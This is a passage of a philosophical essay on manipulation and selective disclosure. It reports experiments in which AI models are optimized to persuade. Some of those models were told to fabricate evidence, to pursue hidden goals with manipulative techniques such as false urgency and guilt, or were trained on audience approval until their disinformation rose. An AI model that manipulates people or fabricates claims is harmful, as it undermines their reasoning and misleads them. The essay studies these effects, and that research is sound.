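Cohen's 2025 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarizes, helps to explain why that verdict is hard to accept. Cohen argues that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how aptly people can describe it as operating someone like a mechanism, and that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. Features that make the description more apt include intending to influence people in that way, getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects on the target, and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

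The collector's trial treats readers a little like mechanisms, since it measures which input produces the most conviction, and nobody tells them about it. But a correct proof doesn't exploit a vulnerability or do anything to careful readers that they wouldn't want. Green's campaign has more of the features of manipulation, because she concealed her priorities (on the reading that makes her case troubling) and her voters got policies they opposed. Cohen's approach draws no sharp line between the two cases, but the proof is much closer to being innocent.

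If the collector isn't a manipulator, the fault might be insincerity. People are insincere when they present themselves as believing or feeling something they don't. The speaker in Trust Me is insincere every time they scold a liar, and Klenk's politician is insincere if she speaks as someone who loves the environment. An unsigned proof doesn't express any attitude. The collector would be insincere if they added a note saying "This is the proof that convinced me" when some other proof had. But the note would be dishonest however the collector had chosen the proof, so insincerity doesn't explain what might be wrong with selection for effect.

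Disrespect is a more promising charge, because it can apply even when nobody says anything false. For Mills, manipulators use reasons as levers, and philosophers influenced by Kant object to treating a person as a device to operate instead of someone to reason with. A collector who would have sent the fallacy if it had won regards readers in that way. That would be a bad trait, and it fits Baron's account of manipulativeness as a vice. But a person can have a vice without acting on it, and this collector sent readers an argument they could check for themselves and were free to reject. The disrespect is in the collector's willingness to send the fallacy, and readers would have a complaint if they had received it.

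Massimo Renzo's account, which the encyclopedia entry also describes, supports this distinction. He objects that manipulators use people's reasoning for their own ends, but he also requires that they try to make their targets respond badly to their reasons, either by doing the wrong thing or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. Without that requirement, a shopkeeper who sold a good umbrella by describing it truthfully would be manipulating the customer. The collector may seem to use readers' reasoning in the way Renzo objects to, but doesn't try to make them reason badly, so on his account there is no manipulation.

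The remaining possibility is that the collector did nothing wrong. Sophie Gibert's view would support this, since she argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Voters may have a right not to be misled about what a candidate will do in office, and a friend may have a right to honesty, so Green and the speaker in Trust Me could both have infringed a right. But people have no obvious right not to be sent a correct proof that was chosen for being the most convincing. A reader who dislikes unsolicited mail has a complaint, but it would apply equally to a proof that the collector had picked at random.

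Choosing a message for its effect doesn't seem to wrong anyone when every candidate is a correct proof and readers follow the steps. Few persuasive messages meet those conditions, and the clinic's heart letter does not. A valid proof from true premises stays conclusive whatever else the reader learns. The letter gives patients a true reason to book, but a patient might reasonably decide not to after learning how small the benefit is or what side effects the vaccine has. When the staff mailed the letter that led to the most bookings, they also determined which true facts the other patients on the list would hear from them.

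## True facts, selectively reported

A patient weighing the clinic's heart letter has to consider how it reached her, because that partly determines how much it should influence her. A reader can check one of the twelve proofs without considering this.

### Three studies out of ten

Suppose researchers have run ten studies on whether a supplement prevents colds. Before seeing any of them, a reader thinks the supplement is as likely to work as not. If it works, each study has a 2/3 chance of favoring it, and if it doesn't, each has a 1/3 chance. The supplement company knows all ten results. Whenever at least three are favorable, it sends the reader accurate reports of three favorable studies and doesn't mention the other seven.

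A reader who takes the three studies for a random sample will calculate that the chance of all three favoring the supplement is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, if it works, and 1/27 if it doesn't. The evidence is therefore eight times as likely if the supplement works. If she started at even odds, she ends at 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 0.89.

A reader who knows the company's rule has to ask how likely it was that at least three of the ten studies would be favorable, giving the company three to send.

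- If the supplement works, the chances of none, one and two are (1/3)¹⁰, 10 × (2/3) × (1/3)⁹ and 45 × (2/3)² × (1/3)⁸. They add up to 201/59,049, or 0.003, so the company has three to send with probability 0.997.
- If it doesn't work, 2/3 and 1/3 change places, and the sum is 17,664/59,049, or 0.299. The company still has three to send with probability 0.701.

Her probability for the claim is 0.997 / (0.997 + 0.701), or about 0.59. A single favorable study picked at random would have raised it to 0.67, so the three hand-picked studies are weaker evidence than one random study. If the company had picked its three from fifty studies instead of ten, her probability should have stayed very close to 0.50, because fifty studies of a useless supplement would nearly always include three favorable ones.

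The reader at 0.89 has done her arithmetic correctly, but she started from a false premise about how the studies reached her. To reason well in this example, she needs to know how the studies were selected, not the sender's motive. If journals had rejected the unfavorable studies and the company had sent three of the published ones in good faith, she would have been just as wrong to treat them as a random sample of all the research.

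Suspicion protects her surprisingly well. If she thinks it equally likely that the company picked three studies at random and that it followed its actual rule, she ends at about 0.64, much closer to 0.59 than to 0.89. Three favorable studies are themselves a sign of selection, because a company that selects can produce them about 85 percent of the time, while three random studies would all be favorable only one time in six.

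### How far people discount

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that tested whether people make this kind of correction. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Balls marked A made up 45 percent of the red urn and 10 percent of the yellow one. The percentages were reversed for balls marked D, and B and C fell in between. One student, the sender, saw the urn's color and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to another student, the receiver. The receiver then stated how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more the higher the receiver's estimate was, and receivers earned more, on average, for accuracy. Senders could hide balls but not fake them, and everyone knew how many balls had been drawn and how many the sender could show.

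Receivers became more skeptical when senders had more balls to choose from. Their average guess after seeing a single A was 0.82 if the sender had drawn only that ball, and 0.64 if the sender had picked it from fifty. But they discounted only about two thirds to four fifths as much as they should have. Their guesses were about 12 percentage points too high on average when senders showed three balls out of fifty, and about 5 points too high when senders showed three out of ten.

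The smaller error is partly due to how the urns were filled. Ten draws from a yellow urn produce three or more A's only 7 percent of the time, so three A's picked from ten draws are still strong evidence of a red urn, and even a receiver who ignored selection would not be far wrong. Fifty draws from a yellow urn produce three or more A's 89 percent of the time. Selection misleads receivers most when favorable evidence for a false claim is easy to find.

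Farina and colleagues show that a mix of people who allow fully for selection and people who take what they see at face value would explain the receivers' errors. If that is right, a company that sends the three favorable studies to a thousand people leaves the first group at 0.59 and the second at 0.89, rather than leaving everyone slightly too confident.

A minority of senders, 17 percent of those who could show three balls out of fifty, declined to exploit this. They showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed their worst when it was yellow, although this cost them money. Confusion about the rules wouldn't explain this, since they played well whenever the urn was red. The researchers call them "deception averse". These students apparently thought that showing someone a real ball could be deceptive.

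### When interested senders disclose everything

Under some conditions, a skeptical reader can infer everything the company would like to hide. Suppose she knows there are ten studies, has time to read them all, and treats every missing one as unfavorable. If the company has six favorable studies but sends only three, she assumes the other seven are unfavorable and gives the claim a probability of 0.06. If it sends all six, she gives the claim a probability of 0.80, which is what the full evidence supports. Holding back any favorable study would make her less confident in the claim, so the company sends all six, and she can infer that the other four are unfavorable. Economists call this *unravelling*.

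Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but may not misstate them. If the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, then in equilibrium, where each responds as well as possible to the other, the buyer assumes the worst about anything left out, so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, say three out of ten. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the three most favorable facts, and the buyer expects him to. The supplement company follows essentially the same rule. The buyer isn't fooled, but she can't recover the information he left out, however skeptical she is.

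Competition between senders is the traditional remedy for selective reporting. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a decision maker who understands the senders' incentives and knows which facts matter may not need it. Competition is not always enough for a decision maker who lacks this knowledge, but it helps more when the senders' interests are sufficiently opposed. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the senders reveal everything if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known.

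Suppose a rival that sells a different cold remedy sends the reader three unfavorable studies whenever it has them. If both companies have three to send, a naive reader sees three on each side and returns to 0.50. An informed reader also arrives at 0.50, because a split that gives each side at least three studies is equally likely whether the supplement works or not. Competition has corrected the naive reader's mistake without her having to notice it. But because each company has room for only three studies, readers learn nothing in the roughly 70 percent of cases where both have three to send. When one company has fewer than three to send, an informed reader can be almost certain which side is right.

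Even without limits on space, unravelling often fails. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed good information and withheld bad. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, so they withheld bad information because it worked. When senders in the urn experiment could show everything they had drawn, they showed about two thirds of it, and receivers who saw nothing guessed 10 to 15 points too high.

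*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, another laboratory study, found that senders disclosed more bad news when a product had two attributes to report on instead of one. The senders expected that revealing only one attribute would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more skeptical. Silence can also work on perfectly rational buyers if they can't tell whether the seller has any data, because it may only mean that nobody ran a study.

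A law that only requires disclosure would do little about selection. Senders in the urn experiment who could show up to three balls out of ten or fifty showed three nearly every time. Farina and colleagues conclude that requiring them to show all three would change little, because the distortion came from which balls they picked.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

Even if a law forced senders to report every result they obtained, they could still choose which investigation to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much a sender can gain from this choice, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides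 which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the judge knows what he decided, and he must report the outcome honestly.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because the probability of guilt is only 0.3. If he always finds out the truth, she convicts the guilty 30 percent. His best choice is an investigation that comes out "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones.

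Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and all of them get the result "guilty". So do 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, or 3/7 of them. When the judge hears "guilty", the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. The other 40 defendants are certainly innocent, and she acquits them. She convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

The prosecutor can't do better. If his investigation pointed to any more innocent people, the probability of guilt after a "guilty" result would fall below 0.5, and the judge would acquit everyone. The example assumes that she convicts when the probability is exactly 0.5, but he could still get about 59 convictions if she required 0.51. A standard of 0.9 would limit him to about 33 convictions, and only 3 of those people would be innocent.

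The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, updates correctly on every result, and is right that half the people she convicts are guilty. The prosecutor keeps his advantage even though she knows what he is doing. The supplement company, by contrast, raises a reader's belief to 0.89 only because the reader is wrong about how it chose the studies. Once the reader knows, her belief drops to 0.59.

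This holds only as long as the judge knows the design. If the prosecutor secretly switched to an investigation that came out "guilty" for everybody, the judge would still think the result meant a 0.5 probability of guilt when it meant 0.3, just as the supplement company's trusting reader is misled. Kamenica and Gentzkow think their assumption is realistic where the law or the setting binds the sender. For example, *Brady v. Maryland* requires American prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favors the accused, and the major biomedical journals consider only clinical trials that researchers registered before enrolling anyone. Registration makes it harder for a drug company to hide seven trials out of ten. The company can still decide what to test, in whom and against what, so its position becomes less like the supplement company's and more like the prosecutor's.

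### What the two views say

On both views, the supplement company manipulates the reader who ends at 0.89. On Klenk's account, it chose the studies for their effect, not to reveal reasons. On Noggle's Mistake Account, its influence works through a false belief about where the studies came from. The case also fits well with a condition from Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He thinks that changing a person's behavior through a chain of events is manipulation if the chain works only because the person is unaware of it.

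By that condition, the verdict depends on how confident the reader needed to be to buy the supplement. If she would buy it at any probability above 0.55, she would have bought it even knowing the rule, so the selection made her overconfident without changing her decision. If she needed 0.8, it changed her decision too.

The views disagree about a reader who knows the rule and stops at 0.59. She has made no mistake, so on the receiver-side view nobody has manipulated her, though the company may have tried. On the indifference view the company manipulated her too, since it chose the same studies for the same reason. An investigator with only the three studies couldn't tell which reader had received them, or whether anyone had selected them. Farina and colleagues note that detecting selection requires either direct evidence about the sender, such as an audit of how it chooses what to disclose,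 or enough disclosures to reveal a pattern.

The disagreement about the prosecutor is sharper, because he doesn't need a poorly informed judge. On the indifference view, he manipulates her, because he would drop any test that revealed the truth and led to fewer convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow write of "the intent of manipulating her action", though economists, like biologists, often use the word without blame. On the receiver-side view, he doesn't manipulate her. Gorin's later definition, on which manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, is hard to apply here, because the prosecutor deliberately chooses an investigation that fails to separate innocent people from guilty ones, but the judge's confidence tracks exactly what its results are worth.

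The judge's probability of guilt rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for 30 innocent people, which someone might call a mistake. But every imperfect test raises suspicion about somebody innocent, and a doctor who orders one isn't manipulating anyone. The prosecutor differs because he could have ordered a perfect test and preferred this one, which is a fact about him and not about the judge's reasoning.

The prosecutor's conduct is still open to serious objections. Thirty innocent people are convicted out of every hundred defendants, and they have the strongest complaint. The judge has one too. If she acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, she would be right about 70 defendants out of 100. With the prosecutor's investigation she is also right about 70, the 30 guilty and the 40 she acquits. A full investigation would have made her right every time. But her complaint is about what he failed to find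 out, and it has force because a prosecutor owes the court a serious attempt to find the truth. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test, another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, can also design the test to suit itself, but it owes its customers much less.

### What the models leave out

In all these models, the receiver knows the rules of the game. Farina and colleagues told their participants how many balls the sender had drawn, but they point out that in real life often only the sender knows this. Someone who never considers that the facts may have been selected can't discount them for it, unlike the reader who thought selection was as likely as not.

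Telling people how a sender chose its message would help with this, but only if they can work out what that implies about the message. The supplement reader learns what she needs from "We picked these three studies from ten because they were favorable," but a patient learns much less from "We tested twelve letters and this one got the most bookings." Choosing letters by bookings will tend to eliminate those that dwell on side effects, but the patient would have to know what the other letters said to judge how much she had missed.

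Readers also have limited attention, and someone who receives all ten studies may read none of them. Farina and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a compressed format, as they do with nutrition labels. This works in the supplement example because the studies are equally reliable, so the reader needs to know only that six of the ten were favorable. Real studies differ in size and quality, so whoever writes the summary has to decide how to weight them, which creates another opportunity for selection.

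When people can take in only one or two facts, a sender who chooses well can even help them. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigners who learn what individual people care about and choose what to tell each of them accordingly. Both sides can benefit, depending on factors such as how much the senders compete and whether people are wary of the data collection. A clinic that sent the heart letter only to patients with heart disease might be an example, since the fact in it matters most to them.

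The models also reduce persuasion to changes in probability. The judge can't be tired or frightened, and the wording of the odds doesn't affect her. The clinic's letters could affect patients in ways the models leave out. A patient who knew exactly how the staff had chosen the heart letter might still be too alarmed by it.

Finally, selective reporting harms people who aren't fooled by it. Suppose an honest company runs only three studies, all favorable, and sends them to a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that the company picked them from ten. The evidence supports a confidence of 0.89, but she settles on 0.64. She has reasoned well, and nobody has tried to mislead her. She is underconfident because other companies report selectively and she can't tell this one apart from them.

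## Experiments on AI systems optimized to persuade

Unlike the supplement company, which chose three studies once and sent them to everybody, an AI system can choose again at every turn of a conversation, after reading what the person has just written. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built such a system and tested it on people in Britain. Their experiments measured how much choosing messages for their effect increases persuasion, and how it affects their accuracy.

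### Picking the best of twelve replies

Across three experiments, 76,977 participants, many of whom took part more than once, rated their agreement from 0 to 100 with a policy statement, such as that the UK should allow police to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Most participants then chatted for an average of nine minutes with an AI model that argued for the statement, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

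To build the selector, the researchers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuasive it would be by the end. In the later experiments, each time a participant wrote something, the persuading model produced 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant saw only the one this scoring model rated highest. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates. No person picks the individual replies, but each is selected for its predicted persuasiveness. Unlike the clinic, which tested its letters on its own patients, the scoring model extrapolates from what persuaded earlier participants.

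With two Meta models that anyone can download and modify, selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. Conversations also contained 1.15 more fact-checkable claims, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points.

The gains from selection were much smaller for the leading commercial models of early 2025, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Selection made no detectable difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The weighted average gain was 0.63 points, on top of an effect of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models, which their developers have already trained heavily, give more consistent replies, so the scoring model has less variation to select from.

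The researchers also picked out about 9,000 unusually persuasive conversations and trained the open models to imitate them. The trained models were not detectably more persuasive (+0.26 points), but the share of their claims that were accurate rose by 4.89 percentage points. So using what worked on earlier people does not always make messages less accurate. Accuracy may have risen because the researchers had first thrown out the conversations held by the weakest models, and in these experiments larger models made fewer false claims. In Sober's terms, the researchers selected *for* persuasiveness, but this may also have been a selection *of* accurate conversations, from which the models would then have learned to be more accurate.

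The comparison isolates selection well in one respect. The researchers gave the persuading model the same instructions whether or not the scoring model chose its replies, and they assigned persuasion strategies at random in both groups. The 2.32 points are therefore what selection adds when the sender is already trying to persuade.

But those shared instructions also limit the comparison, because they directed the model to win the user over to the stance without revealing that aim. The researchers didn't compare selected replies with replies written only to inform, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a sender stops informing people and starts selecting for effect. The scoring model also never chose between, say, a story and a list of statistics, because all the candidates at a given turn followed the same strategy. The researchers think selecting across strategies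 would probably have persuaded people more.

### True and false claims

Neither a rating that moves from 40 to 50 nor a booking at the clinic shows whether the person weighed a reason. To find out what made the conversations persuasive, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and a version of it with web search rated their accuracy. Both the counts and the ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

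Of the eight strategies, instructing the model to lead with facts and evidence was the most persuasive, with an effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a model instructed only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies, listening at length before arguing and appealing to the user's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Across all conditions, information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

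This suggests that persuasive AI may work by giving people reasons, but the strategy that produced the most claims also produced less accurate ones. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies.

Extra claims also seem to explain only part of the scoring model's gain. At 0.30 points each, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, roughly 15 percent of the 2.32-point gain. This estimate is crude, because a claim may count for more in a conversation that contains few of them, but it suggests that most of the gain came from something else. That could be better facts, a warmer tone or a closer fit with what the person had just written. An account that defines manipulation by how a message works on the receiver would judge these differently, and the persuasion figures don't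 show which of them was responsible.

The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. If the open models started near that average, then by a rough calculation selection gave each person about 0.8 more accurate claims and 0.3 more inaccurate ones, which is a larger percentage increase for the inaccurate claims.

To test whether false claims persuade better, the researchers told one large open model to make up evidence whenever a fabrication would be more persuasive than the truth. It persuaded no better than the same model told to use facts (−0.73 points, not statistically significant). Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. They tentatively conclude that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, not a cause of persuasion.

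The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so the test can't show much about whether lying works. This limitation matters less on the Mistake Account, under which someone who changes their mind because of a false statistic has made a mistake even if a true one would have worked as well.

### Beating the debaters

If persuasion depends on how many claims a speaker can produce, AI should out-persuade people because it writes faster. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues matched AI models against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The AI models,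 instructed to provide information, moved participants 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. The AI, which normally wrote 294 words in less than a second, still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited it to about the same speed and length as a debater, roughly 50 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, and its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

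Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75 percent. People's ratings fit the same pattern. Under the limits, their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was or how well the AI understood them. But the researchers changed speed, length and number of claims together, so they could not show that the number of claims alone made the difference.

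The researchers say they can't distinguish from their data between several reasons why claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might make it more likely that one matters to a particular person. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

On the first two explanations, the AI persuades by giving reasons, provided its claims are true and relevant. On the receiver-side view, only false claims and the one-sided choice of facts would then be objectionable. The third explanation is more worrying, though relying on the number of arguments isn't always foolish. If a persuader could find many arguments only for a good case, the number would be evidence that the case was good. When an AI can produce 37 claims for either side of an issue, the number is no longer evidence, and a listener who still relies on it makes the same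 kind of mistake as the supplement company's trusting reader.

Inaccurate claims moved people about as much as accurate ones, and participants were nearly unable to detect the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up. These results show that participants couldn't protect themselves by reasoning, but they leave open whether participants reasoned badly, because a careful person who can't check a claim during a chat will give a false one as much weight as a true one.

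A follow-up in September 2026 provides some evidence that participants did think about what they read. Psychologists generally expect attitudes that people form without much thought to fade faster, so the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' if its speed had simply overwhelmed people. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI's effect had not faded faster, but so little of either effect remained that the comparison is weak.

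### Taking the facts out

Researchers can also remove claims from a message rather than count them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited American adults who believed a conspiracy theory and had an AI model argue against it. In the standard version, participants' confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by 3.8 points.

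The model without facts still told people that the theory was false, then used analogies, stories and appeals to feelings. For example, it asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. In a second experiment, people who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, became 1.4 points less confident, so some of the 3.8 points may not be due to persuasion.

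In another version, the researchers told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, while still giving the relevant facts and counterarguments. Confidence fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. The model used about as many facts as before but made much less effort to build rapport. A sender-side theorist who treats the instructions as the sender's aim could say that the model manipulated people in the standard version but not in this one, even though both groups heard similar evidence and changed their minds to a similar degree.

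Telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference either. This is evidence against the idea that the influence depended on being hidden, at least in this setting. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from concealment or from trying to persuade.

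These findings may not carry over to politics. Many popular conspiracy theories are false, so the AI usually had the better evidence, whereas both sides can cite facts on a question like facial recognition. Costello and colleagues also note that their instruction removed several things at once, including facts, citations and precision. They suggest that future experiments vary the amount of evidence and how it is selected, among other features.

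### Training a model on approval

Selecting replies one at a time leaves the persuading model unchanged, but a developer can also train the model on the winning messages. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, and a simulated audience of 20 characters played by another AI model voted for one. The researchers then trained the writing model on the winners and, in a variant, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

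Winning more votes usually went with more dishonesty. Trained with the audience's comments, Qwen won about 57.5 percent of its social media contests against its untrained version, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from a low 1.66 percent to 4.79 percent, an increase of 189 percent. This happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. As at the news site, the selection favored messages that the people in charge did not want.

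Approval and dishonesty did not always rise together. Training Qwen on only the winning sales pitches improved its results by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but raised the share of pitches that misrepresented the product from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.78 percent to between 5 and 7 percent.

Simulated audiences may also prefer different things from real ones. El and Zou tested this in one case by asking people to choose between product descriptions written by the trained and untrained Llama. People preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The training therefore worked on people, but the comparisons don't show whether they liked the exaggerations or something harmless.

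### Would the scoring model have picked another reply?

Klenk's first condition concerns whether a sender would have chosen a different method if this one had revealed no reasons. The researchers who ran the 2025 experiments did not test their scoring model against this condition, so applying it is a matter of interpretation, but they describe the system's rule clearly enough to try.

Suppose a participant worries about the cost of a rail project, and the scoring model picks a reply that cites a relevant and accurate figure. If facts helped the reply persuade, as the results on information density suggest, the scoring model would probably have rated the same reply lower without the figure and picked another. Taken literally, the condition then does not count the scoring model's choice as manipulation, just as it did not count what the clinic's staff did.

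The scoring model ranks candidates only by predicted persuasion, so if the effect stays the same, the verdict reverses, as it did for the staff. The model's choice is also manipulative under Klenk's later definition.

A more direct sign of indifference is that selection increased the share of inaccurate claims, since a made-up statistic doesn't reveal a reason. The scoring model's rule doesn't penalize falsity, so a false claim lowers a reply's score only if the model predicts that it will make the reply less persuasive.

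Some candidate replies came from a model that the researchers had told to lead with evidence. In those conversations, that instruction partly explains which replies were available. But it recommended evidence as a tool for persuasion, so it doesn't reflect much concern for the participant's reasons either.

Researchers could measure how often the literal condition holds by deleting the evidence from each winning reply and having the scoring model rate it again alongside the other candidates. If the stripped reply usually lost, the system would depend heavily on giving reasons, or on what looked like reasons. If it usually still won, the evidence would rarely have affected the choice. This test would need no new participants, and it would replace a question about the sender's attitude with one about how a rule behaves.

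### Looking for manipulation in the message

In Google DeepMind's evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people by deliberately getting around or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This definition is about how a message works on the receiver, and only the word "deliberately" concerns how the sender chose the message.

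The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health. In one group they told the model to pursue a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, using specific manipulative techniques. In another they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read arguments on cards instead of chatting. Afterwards the researchers measured how people's beliefs had changed and gave them a chance to act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

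To measure manipulation itself, they had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or treating them as outsiders
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one manipulative cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when the researchers asked for such cues, and in 8.8 percent when they didn't. Yet on public policy, people in the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they changed their beliefs or in what they did afterwards. On investment and health, asking for manipulation increased some changes of belief. In the health conversations, the model that wasn't asked to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

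People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move toward the model's position, while people moved more when the model made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These correlations may reflect who received the cues rather than what the cues did. For instance, a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

The definition is about the receiver's reasoning, but the researchers counted features of the text. They treated the cues as a proxy for harm to the process of reasoning and did not check whether any particular participant reasoned badly. A tester can run a text search before a product reaches the public, but the search will miss manipulation that takes another form. The eight cues do not include inaccurate statistics or one-sided evidence, and even the comparison group's cards gave a one-sided selection of arguments.

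The evaluation might therefore flag little in a best-of-k system that persuades people with many claims, a quarter of them false, but it could flag a guilt trip that no selection process had favored and that affected no one. A regulator applying the EU's ban, which covers both a system's objective and its effect, would need to examine the wording of the messages, how the system chooses them, and how they affect people.

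### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies selection and argument quality independently. The 2025 experiments compared selected with unselected replies, but argument quality changed along with selection. Costello and colleagues varied how much evidence the AI gave but did not select replies for their effect. An experiment that varied both independently would have four groups. People would read either strong or weak arguments, and within each kind the reply would be either picked at random from the candidates or the one a scoring model rated most persuasive.

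Researchers would have to judge the strength of the arguments separately from their persuasiveness, or the comparison would be circular. Political issues are a poor choice because experts would disagree about which arguments are good. Questions with a known answer would work better, such as whether a particular medicine prevents an illness. A strong argument might describe a large, well-run trial, and a weak one might describe a small favorable study picked from many. Both should be accurate, since otherwise the experiment would measure the effect of lying.

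The most important question is how well people distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. Someone who responds to reasons should change their beliefs much more in response to a strong argument than a weak one. Selecting messages for persuasiveness would threaten that ability if it helped weak arguments more than strong ones. The invented figures below show two possible results, in points of belief change.

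| How the researchers choose the message | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| For its effect, if selection leaves judgment intact | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| For its effect, if selection undermines judgment | 12 | 11 | 1 |

Selection makes messages more persuasive in both results, and a study that measured only average persuasion for strong arguments would report the same 12 points for each. The results differ only for weak arguments. In the last row, selection with the scoring model has produced presentations of weak arguments that work almost as well as strong ones, which the receiver-side view would call subverting reason.

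The researchers could then tell all the participants how they had chosen the message, show them the remaining evidence, and ask again what they believed. If selection had only picked out a clear explanation of a strong argument, people should reverse little of their change in belief, like the readers of the twelve proofs. If they reversed much more of it than people who had read a random message, selection had probably changed their beliefs through something other than the evidence.

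The experiment would have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size, and in the 2025 experiments selection added only 2.32 points even for the models it helped most. Researchers could increase their chances of detecting a difference by using models whose replies vary a lot, or by letting the scoring model choose between strategies.

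No result would refute Klenk's account, because by his definition choosing a message purely for its effect is manipulative in every condition. But the experiment would show how closely his verdict is related to harm to receivers. Researchers could get a first indication without recruiting participants, by asking experts to rank the twelve candidates by the strength of their arguments and checking how often the experts' top choice is also the one the scoring model rates highest.

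## Messages that bypass reason by accident, and accounts that join the two views

The models in those experiments had instructions to persuade people, but someone with no such aim can still distort another person's decision. Suppose a surgeon is telling a patient the risk of an operation. The trial she relies on reported survival, so she says that 90 out of 100 patients survive. He agrees to the operation, though he would have refused if she had said that 10 out of 100 die. She doesn't know that the wording matters and would have been content with either decision.

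The doctor couldn't have avoided influencing the patient. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, doctors must state such a risk in terms of deaths or survivals, and a doctor who gives both figures still has to put one first. But it isn't obvious whether she manipulated him, merely influenced him, or did him some wrong that is not manipulation.

### The same mistake with three causes

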